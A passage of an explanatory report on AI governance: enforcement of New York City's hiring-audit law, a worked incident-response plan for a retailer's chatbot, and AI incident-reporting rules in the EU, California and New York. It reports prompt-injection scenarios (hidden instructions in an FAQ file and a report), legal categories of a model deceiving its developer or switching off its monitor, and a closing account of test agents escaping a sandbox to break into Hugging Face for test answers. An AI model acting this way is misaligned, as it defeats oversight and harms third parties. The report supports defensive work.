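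The city relied mainly on complaints, which is a bad way to find employers who hide their use of a tool, because applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them. Those who did complain might not have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

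The department had few means of doing better. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. But the department also made little use of the help available, since DLA Piper reports that staff did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

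The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, train staff and examine audits more closely. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

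In 2026 the city changed the leadership and funding of enforcement more than the rules. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the US Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, expanded the department's budget and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that stricter enforcement would follow "if" the department carried out the recommendations.

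### Whether hiring became fairer

The three studies show that few employers published audits, many of those audits revealed little, and the city's checks missed likely violations. None of the studies measured whether hiring became fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design prevents researchers from knowing whether it has reduced or increased discrimination.

The published ratios cannot settle this, because no matching set exists from before the law. Even comparing one year with the next is difficult, because only 13 of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 had a counterpart for 2024. The reports gave few details to identify the software version, so a rise in a ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could reflect a fairer tool, a different set of applicants or a new choice of data. The ratio also covers only one stage of hiring, so a tool could start advancing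 more women while the managers who interview them hire as before.

A better study would compare who got jobs before and after July 2023 at employers the law covers and at similar employers elsewhere, but the law does not require anyone to publish the data needed. Similar gaps in data make it hard to tell whether AI risk frameworks in general reduce harm.

### How much better drafting could fix

Many of the failures came from the way the city wrote the law, so people who favour compulsory audits can fairly argue that the results don't discredit audits in general. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones available. They also want each audit to identify the tool's version and cover more groups. A future law could remove most null compliance by requiring every large employer to file either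 an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. It could also cover any software that scores applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score.

This defence holds for most of the faults, but better drafting would not fix them all. Applicants could still decline to state their race or sex, and ratios for small groups would still be erratic. A stronger law would also have to overcome opposition from the companies it would regulate. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool, so the loophole in Local Law 144 was probably not just the result of careless drafting.

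Connecticut modelled part of a 2026 law on New York's but left out the bias audits. From October 2027, employers there will mainly have to tell people about the tools they use. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to test their tools for such effects even where no law requires an audit. In Illinois, an employer that finds such an effect must also address it.

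## How an AI incident response plan works

A company finds out whether its incident response plan works only when a product fails, although an audit can confirm that the plan exists. Most companies adapt their plans from computer security.

### The security model

The usual starting point for an AI incident response plan is NIST SP 800-61. The 2012 edition, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops further harm before anyone knows the cause. Eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind, such as malicious software.

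Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that edition with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that incidents used to be fairly rare and that organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait to learn from an incident, so staff pass on lessons as soon as they find them. Their version has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. It leaves out most step-by-step instructions because they change too quickly for a fixed document. The four phases are still used, for example in the Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *AI Incident Response* (2026).

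Much of this applies to AI, including the advice on roles, escalation and record-keeping, but the definition of an incident is too narrow. Nelson and colleagues define an incident as an event that threatens information or computer systems "without lawful authority", or breaks a law or a security or acceptable use policy. An assistant that promises customers refunds they are not owed may do none of these things. There is also no malware or intruder to eradicate, and only the supplier has a backup of the model.

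NIST has started to look at whether existing guidance is sufficient. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Response*, propose two projects, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so it may not help a retailer much with refunds.

### Two guides written for AI

In-Q-Tel's guidebook is mostly about people and decisions. Brennen lists nine topics that a company's policy should cover:

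1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to triage incidents
4. how to reproduce and verify a failure
5. when to keep watching a problem and when to step in
6. how to keep track of affected systems and data
7. what to communicate during and after the incident
8. who is accountable for the response
9. who updates the policy

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (January 2026) is mostly about engineering. It sets out a concept called AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS). The guide's criteria for assessing an AI system are observability, meaning how well staff can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how precisely they can stop the part that is failing.

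| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see what it is doing** | Ideal: they find the faulty part and stop only that | Limited control: they watch the failure continue |
| **Staff cannot see what it is doing** | Limited observation: they stop far more than necessary | Unmanaged: they can do neither |

One of the guide's invented scenarios closely resembles the retailer's situation. An attacker hides an instruction in the FAQ file that a call centre's AI assistant consults, and the assistant starts telling callers that all returns are free. The news spreads on social media and returns overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the firm that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its records, and the company suspends its use of AI. The guide also describes a better outcome, in which monitoring software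 detects the altered file and switches to a backup copy.

Each guide makes up for the other's weaknesses. If a retailer settled all nine of In-Q-Tel's topics but built only one switch, its manager would have full authority but could only turn everything off. Even excellent switches might go unused if the retailer had not named a manager. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) states that it covers only detection, analysis, containment and recovery, and that it is not a list of best practices.

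The Japanese guide also describes a future AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause of a failure and choose the smallest effective containment measure. This would be quick, but the guide supports the idea only with hypothetical cases, and an AI judge could misread the failure or have the same fault as the system it is judging. The retailer would do better to settle the nine topics first, which takes a few meetings, and use the Japanese criteria when it next redesigns the assistant.

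*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities but left them out of their ten most important. These rankings are opinions about security, not measurements of harm avoided, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

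### Preparation

Preparation starts with an inventory, because staff need to know a system exists before they can switch it off. For each AI system, the retailer lists the model, its version and supplier, the data the system reads, the actions it can take and the person responsible for it.

The plan then names a decision-maker. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and note that senior leaders may keep that power for themselves when a service is critical. The retailer gives it to the duty manager, who may turn off any function of the assistant at any hour without asking anyone. When a contact does not answer, NIST's 2012 guide suggests calling again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, and then going up one level of management at a time until somebody responds.

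Staff also need severity levels, so that they do not argue at night about how serious a problem is. The 2012 guide rates incidents by whether a service still works and whether anyone has stolen, changed or deleted information. On both scales, an assistant that cheerfully promises the wrong refunds would score "None". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the field has no standard classification to use instead, so the retailer writes its own, based on harm to people:

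| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious or permanent harm to anyone | The assistant reveals a customer's address to a stranger | Turn the function off at once, then investigate; tell the board that night |
| 2 | Customers are being misled or losing money, and the number is growing | Wrong refund promises rise sharply | Duty manager contains it the same day, weekends included |
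| 3 | More errors than usual, but easy to put right | Wrong opening hours for one shop | Head of customer service deals with it the next working day |
| 4 | A single error within the limits in the risk register, or a near miss | A clerk catches one mistaken refund | Log it and review it weekly |

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, so Brennen recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system in the meantime. The retailer's one-page plan for refunds gives the duty manager the steps for turning off the refund function, the place to send customers and the message to show them. Written instructions like these may well save time. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers resolved incidents in Microsoft's cloud services faster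 when they had a troubleshooting guide, though some of the difference may be because engineers write guides for problems they already understand.

The page also needs a phone number that the supplier answers at weekends. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts require suppliers to disclose incidents, and that suppliers take part in planning and exercises. The retailer should also ask for notice of model changes.

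Finally, the retailer rehearses its plan, starting with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute version in which participants play roles around a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector used to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Such a discussion can reveal that two managers each think the other is in charge. The retailer also holds a live drill to find problems that discussion would miss, such as an out-of-date emergency number for the supplier. One Saturday night, someone reports a made-up fault, and a colleague times how long it takes to turn off refunds on a test copy of the assistant.

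### Detection

At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the supplier updates its model. The assistant now wrongly promises a refund in 1 in 50 conversations. Before the update, it gave a customer the wrong returns policy in about 1 in 10,000.

The assistant handles about 139 conversations an hour, so the fault misleads about 11 customers in four hours and 200 in 72 hours. If the retailer honours each promise at an average of £80, it pays about £900 after four hours or £16,000 after 72 hours. Paying £16,000 would use most of its £20,000 yearly limit for routine errors.

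The retailer can learn of an incident from people's reports, checks on a sample of conversations, or automatic alarms. Reports matter more for AI than for other software. Chen and colleagues found that humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. One reason may be that nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. But most of the serious incidents were slow or failed services, which machines detect fairly easily. The service returned a bad answer or filtered content wrongly in only 14.5% of serious incidents, and users often had to report those. A retailer whose main problem is bad answers will probably depend on people's reports even more than Microsoft did.

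Sidhu and colleagues point out that for some harms, particularly those spread thinly over many people, the provider and deployer may learn of the incident only if someone affected reports it. The retailer therefore puts a "report a problem" button in the chat. The button is of little use on Friday night, because a customer who has just been promised £80 is happy and will complain only when the money fails to arrive.

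Sampling detects the fault sooner. If 2% of conversations contain a wrong promise and staff check 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, their chance of finding at least one that day is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. At the old error rate, they would find one only about once in 50 days, so even one is suspicious, and two in a day almost certainly mean that something has changed. A smaller fault would take longer to find, because at an error rate of 0.2% staff would have only a one in three chance of finding a wrong promise each day.

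The timing of the checks also matters. If staff spread 200 checks evenly over 24 hours, they read about 33 conversations in the first four hours and have about an even chance of finding a wrong promise. The supplier has announced this update, so the retailer does Friday's checks straight after the update takes effect. At a minute per conversation, one person can read all 200 in a little over three hours and will find the first wrong promise after 50 conversations on average.

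An automatic drift alarm goes off when a measurable quantity changes, such as the number of refunds the assistant promises. Suppose the assistant correctly promises a refund in 5% of conversations, and the fault raises the total to 7%. The expected number of promises in four hours rises from about 28 to 39. An alarm set to go off at 38 would catch the fault in the first four hours a little more than half the time, but random variation would also set it off once or twice a week. Over a full day, the expected number rises from 167 to 233, which is hard to mistake for chance. The retailer therefore has to trade speed against reliability, and staff who have got up for several false alarms may ignore the next. Chen and colleagues report that at Microsoft, 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services.

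### Triage

By 7.40 p.m. the person checking conversations has read 100 and found two wrong promises. Triage means deciding whether a problem is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents in the order they arrive, because a small team could spend its evening on a trivial one.

The checker compares both promises with the order records and confirms that they are wrong. Two errors in 100 conversations could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so nobody yet knows how many customers the fault affects. The incident is level 2 because the number is growing and customers may spend money they will not receive. The checker phones the duty manager, gets no answer, and at 7.55 reaches the head of customer service, who notes the time in case a reporting deadline applies.

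A plan borrowed from security would probably have sent the problem to the security team, which would have looked for an intruder. Incidents go to the wrong team first fairly often. Chen and colleagues found that 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by humans had to move from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors, whose alerts often name the failing service. The retailer avoids this by having the checker describe the harm ("customers promised refunds we don't owe") and using the severity table to decide who gets called.

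If managers wait for more evidence until a meeting at 9 a.m. on Monday, the assistant will have misled roughly 175 customers by then. If they act now and are wrong, some customers will have waited for a clerk unnecessarily.

### Containment

The retailer has six main options. The costs below assume that a fifth of conversations concern refunds and that a clerk can handle ten conversations an hour.

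| Option | Effect on the refund fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | The assistant can no longer pay refunds | It can still promise them |
| Add a filter | A program blocks any reply that promises a refund | It blocks five correct promises for every two wrong ones, and may miss unusual wording |
| Disable a feature | The assistant stops discussing refunds | About 28 customers an hour have to wait for a reply |
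| Fall back to people | Clerks take over the refund conversations | Three clerks at all hours |
| Roll back | The earlier model returns | The retailer loses any improvements in the update, including security fixes, and needs the supplier's help |
| Shut down | No customer gets a wrong answer | About 139 customers an hour get no answer, or the retailer finds 14 clerks |

The head of customer service starts with the mildest option, removing the assistant's permission to pay refunds at 8.30 p.m. This stops the mistaken payments, but the checker soon finds another customer with a written promise. At 10 p.m. the retailer disables the feature, and anyone who asks about a refund sees a message saying that a clerk will reply by noon the next day. The fault has misled about 11 people.

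The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends containing a failure at the smallest possible unit, so that everything else keeps running. This is good advice if staff know which part has failed. Otherwise a narrow measure may miss the fault, as the first one did here, and it is usually safer to stop too much and then restore functions one by one. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Without an expiry date, the retailer's block on discussing refunds could stay in place unnoticed for months.

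### When the supplier controls the model

Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier version believed to be safe, can undo a bad update. Microsoft's engineers used it to resolve 15.2% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but the engineers resolved only 7.6% by correcting code, because rolling back is faster than writing and testing a repair. The retailer doesn't have this option because it can restore only its own instructions and policy file, and neither changed on Friday.

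Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which prevents unexpected changes until the supplier withdraws that version. The retailer could also keep a second supplier's model ready, but it would have to run all its tests on that model in advance, because an untested replacement could easily be worse than the fault. Another option is to work around the problem. In 10.0% of the serious incidents at Microsoft, customers or partners carried out the remedy themselves, for example by rewording their prompts or switching to a stable model on engineers' advice.

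A large bank may be able to negotiate a right to the previous version and a one-hour response from its supplier. A small retailer probably can't, so it needs at least one containment measure that works even when the supplier doesn't respond, such as turning off refunds in its own software.

### Services people depend on

The retailer can turn off one function with little disruption because customers can wait until noon. Shutting down the whole assistant would be much harder. With three clerks on duty, the queue would grow by 109 customers an hour, and some deaf customers may have no practical alternative to the chat.

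For other services, both choices can be dangerous. Suppose a pharmacy used a similar assistant to take repeat prescriptions, and 2% of orders had the wrong dose. Leaving it on could poison someone, and turning it off for a weekend could leave a patient without insulin. Before launch, the pharmacy has to arrange for enough staff to check every order by hand. If it can't, it shouldn't let patients come to depend on the assistant.

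A shutdown immediately costs the company sales, while customers bear much of the harm from leaving a faulty system on. The power to shut a system down, like the power to accept a risk, should therefore belong to someone who does not profit from leaving it on.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, as the retailer's assistant does when it pays a refund. Containment prevents further actions but does not undo those the agent has already completed. In another of the Japanese guide's invented scenarios, an agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night, and the shipment is complete by the time staff notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a real case in which an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the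 machine unusable.

The best protection is to delay each refund. Customers are used to waiting several days for one, so the payment system can hold it for 24 hours without annoying many people. If the retailer contains a fault within four hours, it can then cancel every wrong payment before it goes out. The hold should be longer than the retailer normally needs to detect and contain a fault. When an action can't wait, such as an urgent order, the company can cap its value or ask a person to approve it.

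Stopping an agent can also cause harm. The 2012 guide warns that disconnecting an infected computer may cause malicious software to destroy its data. A stopped agent may leave a task half-finished, such as an order it has cancelled but not refunded. The containment plan should therefore include a search for unfinished tasks and assign a clerk to complete them.

Delaying payment doesn't undo the promises. Eleven people have them in writing from the retailer, and a company may have to honour what its chatbot said, as Air Canada discovered.

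### Evidence

The investigators will need a record of what the assistant did and what it was working from. Ezell and colleagues set out what developers and deployers should keep. For the retailer, the list comes to:

- the exact version of the model, and settings such as temperature
- the retailer's instructions to the assistant
- the customers' messages, the documents the assistant consulted and its replies
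- any reasoning that the model wrote out before replying
- every tool call, meaning a request from the assistant to another program such as the order system, with the result and any error message
- the supplier's and the retailer's records of recent changes
- the time of each event

In security, collecting evidence can conflict with stopping the harm, because investigators may want to watch an intruder for longer. The 2012 guide calls such delay dangerous and warns that the organisation may be liable if the intruder goes on to attack others. The retailer has less reason to wait, because staff can turn off the refund feature for customers and keep studying the same model on a test copy with fake orders.

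Stopping the harm can again conflict with preserving evidence if the supplier withdraws the faulty version, since the retailer may never be able to test it again. After containment, but before asking for a rollback, staff should run a few hundred test questions and save the answers, which takes minutes. If they can't both stop the harm and run the test, they should stop the harm and rely on the logs.

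The 2012 guide recommends that responders work at least in pairs, so that one can write down what happens while the other works. It also recommends keeping a list of everyone who handles the evidence, in case it is needed in court.

The retailer's logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping full logs for a limited period and extending it when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the retailer used the same period and discovered a fault 40 days after it began, the logs from the first ten days would be gone. If the supplier has agreed to keep no customer data, as some do, the retailer's own logs may be the only ones.

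### Investigation

The failure may have had causes besides the supplier's update. Ezell and colleagues recommend looking for several contributing factors, as aviation accident investigators do. They divide these factors into three kinds. System factors come from how people built the AI, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the AI noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply that an AI system thinks like a person.

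The logs show that all 11 wrong promises came after the order system had failed to respond in time. One of the examples in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is very similar: a support agent gives customers generic advice when limits on the number of requests stop it from looking up their orders. To test the idea, the retailer's engineers put refund requests to both versions of the model, with the order system working and with it deliberately disabled. They find these rates of wrong promises:

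| | Order system responds | Order system does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| New model | Under 1% | 50% |

When the order system fails to respond, the new model often replies with a guess, whereas the old one replied with a request to wait. Refund requests make up a fifth of conversations, the order system fails to respond to a fifth of those requests, and the new model gets half of those cases wrong, so 2% of all conversations contain a wrong answer (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5). Neither the update nor the slow order system would have caused the incident alone.

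Further questioning reveals causes within the organisation. The supplier's model was working as designed, but engineers had known for a month that the order system was slow and had given the problem low priority because customers rarely noticed. The program that checks replies passed the wrong promises because it compares them only with the returns policy, not with the order.

Finding several factors gives the retailer several possible repairs, some of which do not depend on the supplier. But a long list of factors may leave nobody responsible for any of them. The retailer can limit this risk by identifying the single change that would have prevented the most harm at the lowest cost, then giving it an owner and a deadline. In this case, the change is a rule in ordinary software that prevents the assistant from discussing a refund until the order has loaded.

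Investigators may find a revealing false assumption in the model's written reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The same symptom can also have very different causes. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, coding errors and misuse as possible reasons for unexpected output.

### Restoration

By Wednesday the engineers have added the new rule and want to turn refunds back on. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to deal with the root causes and verify the repair before returning a system to use. The retailer requires three kinds of test. The assistant must correctly handle the 11 original conversations, each repeated many times because the assistant's replies vary. It must again pass the ordinary tests it passed before the incident, since a repair can break something else. It must also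 handle new refund requests while the order system is down.

Knowing the cause lets the retailer run a much smaller final test. Confirming an error rate below 1 in 10,000 normally takes about 30,000 conversations without a mistake. But this fault appears only in refund requests made when the order system fails, which make up 4% of conversations. Testing about 1,200 of those without a mistake gives the same assurance about this fault, though it doesn't cover faults that arise in other ways.

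Tests can still miss something, so the retailer first turns refunds back on for one customer in ten. If the fault still affected 2% of these conversations, it would mislead about seven people a day instead of 67, and staff would almost certainly find it by checking all 333 conversations. The head of customer service declares the incident over after a week without a wrong promise in the daily samples.

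Recovery also covers the customers. In the four hours before containment, the assistant promised about 39 refunds, some of them wrongly, and one clerk can check them all against the order records in an evening. If containment had taken 72 hours, there would have been about 700 to check. The retailer writes to the 11 affected customers, explains the mistake and pays them.

### Review

The 2012 guide calls learning from incidents one of the most important parts of incident response and the part organisations most often omit. It recommends that staff meet within several days of the end of an incident to establish what happened and when, whether they followed the plan, what information they needed sooner and what they would do differently.

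Staff at the retailer had confirmed the fault by 7.55 p.m. but did not stop the promises until 10 p.m. More than half of the 11 customers received their promise in those two hours. The containment page listed the first measure, removing permission to pay, because its author had thought only about lost money. The retailer then changed the page so that the duty manager disables refund conversations first.

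The failed conversations become a regression test, which engineers repeat after every change to check that old faults have not come back. The retailer will run it whenever the supplier updates the model, before customers see the new version if the supplier allows that. Each incident adds more tests, but passing them shows only that the assistant no longer makes the mistakes the retailer already knows about.

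The incident also adds two entries to the risk register: a bad supplier update, with a likelihood based on one real event instead of a guess, and the slow order system, which had not been listed as a hazard before. Near misses belong in the register too. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically and that no widely adopted system does so for AI. If the checker had caught the fault on a test copy before the update reached any customer, nobody would have been misled, but the order system would have been just as slow and the checking program would still not have detected it.

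## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

The retailer has contained its refund fault, paid the 11 customers and corrected its plan. AI law does not require it to tell a regulator, because the reporting laws cover only much more serious harm or much more capable systems. If the assistant had leaked customers' addresses, EU data protection law would normally have required the retailer to notify the authorities within 72 hours, but that duty applies to any leak of personal data, whether or not AI is involved.

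### Competing definitions

The AI Incident Database's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with several others, is the broadest of the main ones. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The refund fault would qualify because an allegation is enough.

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm to health, property, communities, the environment, the running of critical infrastructure, or human rights and other legally protected rights. It uses the same definition in its 2025 common reporting framework, a voluntary model for incident reports that it intends as a global benchmark. If regulators in different countries asked for the same information, researchers could compare the reports.

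The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Its list of harms resembles the OECD's, but the threshold is higher: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fourth category, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, does not include the word "serious", but the European Commission's draft guidance focuses on large-scale breaches, such as discrimination by recruitment software, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague.

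California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable models, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
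- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also adopted California's wording.

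### Four hard cases

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool is biased, but no single event stands out | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights | No |
| A near miss | Yes | No | No | No, unless it involves deception of the developer |
| One fault causes thousands of small losses | Yes | Probably | Only if the combined harm counts as serious | No |
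| A model deceives its developer but harms nobody | Only if harm nearly followed | No | No | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The biased tool is an awkward case because its harm is visible only in the totals and doesn't happen on any particular day. The OECD's definition covers this by including "an event, circumstance or series of events". The EU definition can also cover it, but a company that never compares rejection rates may never learn that it has something to report.

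Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm spread across many people or deployments counts as one incident or many. Suppose the supplier's Friday update misled 11 customers at each of 10,000 retailers, with wrong promises averaging £80 per customer. Each retailer would see a minor problem costing £880. The supplier, if it looked, would see 110,000 misled customers and £8.8 million in wrong promises. Under a law with a severity threshold, how the harm is counted can determine whether anyone has to report it.

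California's definition is usually narrower than the EU's, but it is wider for deception. Suppose a model secretly turns off the program that monitors it, and an engineer notices an hour later. If nobody was harmed, this is not an incident under the OECD and EU definitions, but the developer may have to report it in California. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception is sensible, since developers run many such tests and would otherwise have to report the deception they were testing for.

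### Deadlines under the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product rules, in the country where it happened. The deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
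- ten days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident, regardless of when the incident began.

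For example, the retailer launches its instalment assistant in 2028, and in January the assistant begins turning down too many applicants from one ethnic group. On 1 March, the monthly comparison of refusal rates shows the gap. If that counts as becoming aware, the retailer must report it by 16 March. The retailer could argue that it became aware only on 10 March, when its lawyers concluded that the gap was unlawful, but a cautious retailer would count from the earlier date. If the same bias affected applicants in several countries, the retailer could have only two days to report it.

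The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, the provider must first tell the authorities what it plans to do, but it does not need their permission.

This rule matters because engineers often investigate a fault by changing the system. If the retailer's staff rewrote the assistant's instructions to see whether the bias disappeared, and kept no copy of the old ones, a regulator might never be able to reproduce the fault. The restriction covers investigations, so it should not prevent the retailer from switching off instalment decisions to protect applicants. The safest course is to switch them off, keep an exact copy of the system, and describe the planned changes in the first report.

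### When the EU duty takes effect

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. The Digital Omnibus kept that date but postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Both the duties and these rules now start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

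Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in effect. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under it before December 2027, although the Omnibus does not state this explicitly.

The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the reporting duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly.

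The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September. It took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* said the final version was expected to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their national authorities by June 2026.

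The Omnibus also requires some providers of high-risk systems to report to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models) instead of national authorities. This applies when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, including for AI in regulated products. The retailer rents its model from another company, so it would still report to its national authority. Because these reports also concern high-risk systems, the AI Office should not expect them before December 2027 either.

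### Reports on the most capable models

Article 55 already places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only the EU and China had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

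The Act sets no deadline in days for this duty, but a voluntary code of practice that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of fundamental rights. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights. In California, the same theft must be reported only if it leads to death or injury or fits one of the state's other categories.

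The first report under the code gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as those in data on near misses. Near misses don't trigger a report on their own. Providers may report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

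### California and New York

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The retailer doesn't have this duty, though its supplier may.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shares California's definition but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The EU deadline for disruption of infrastructure is shorter still, so FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* is only partly right to describe New York's deadline as more demanding than European rules.

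| Regime | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally in force, but probably no effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | In force |
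| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. The researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. They ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The AI agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

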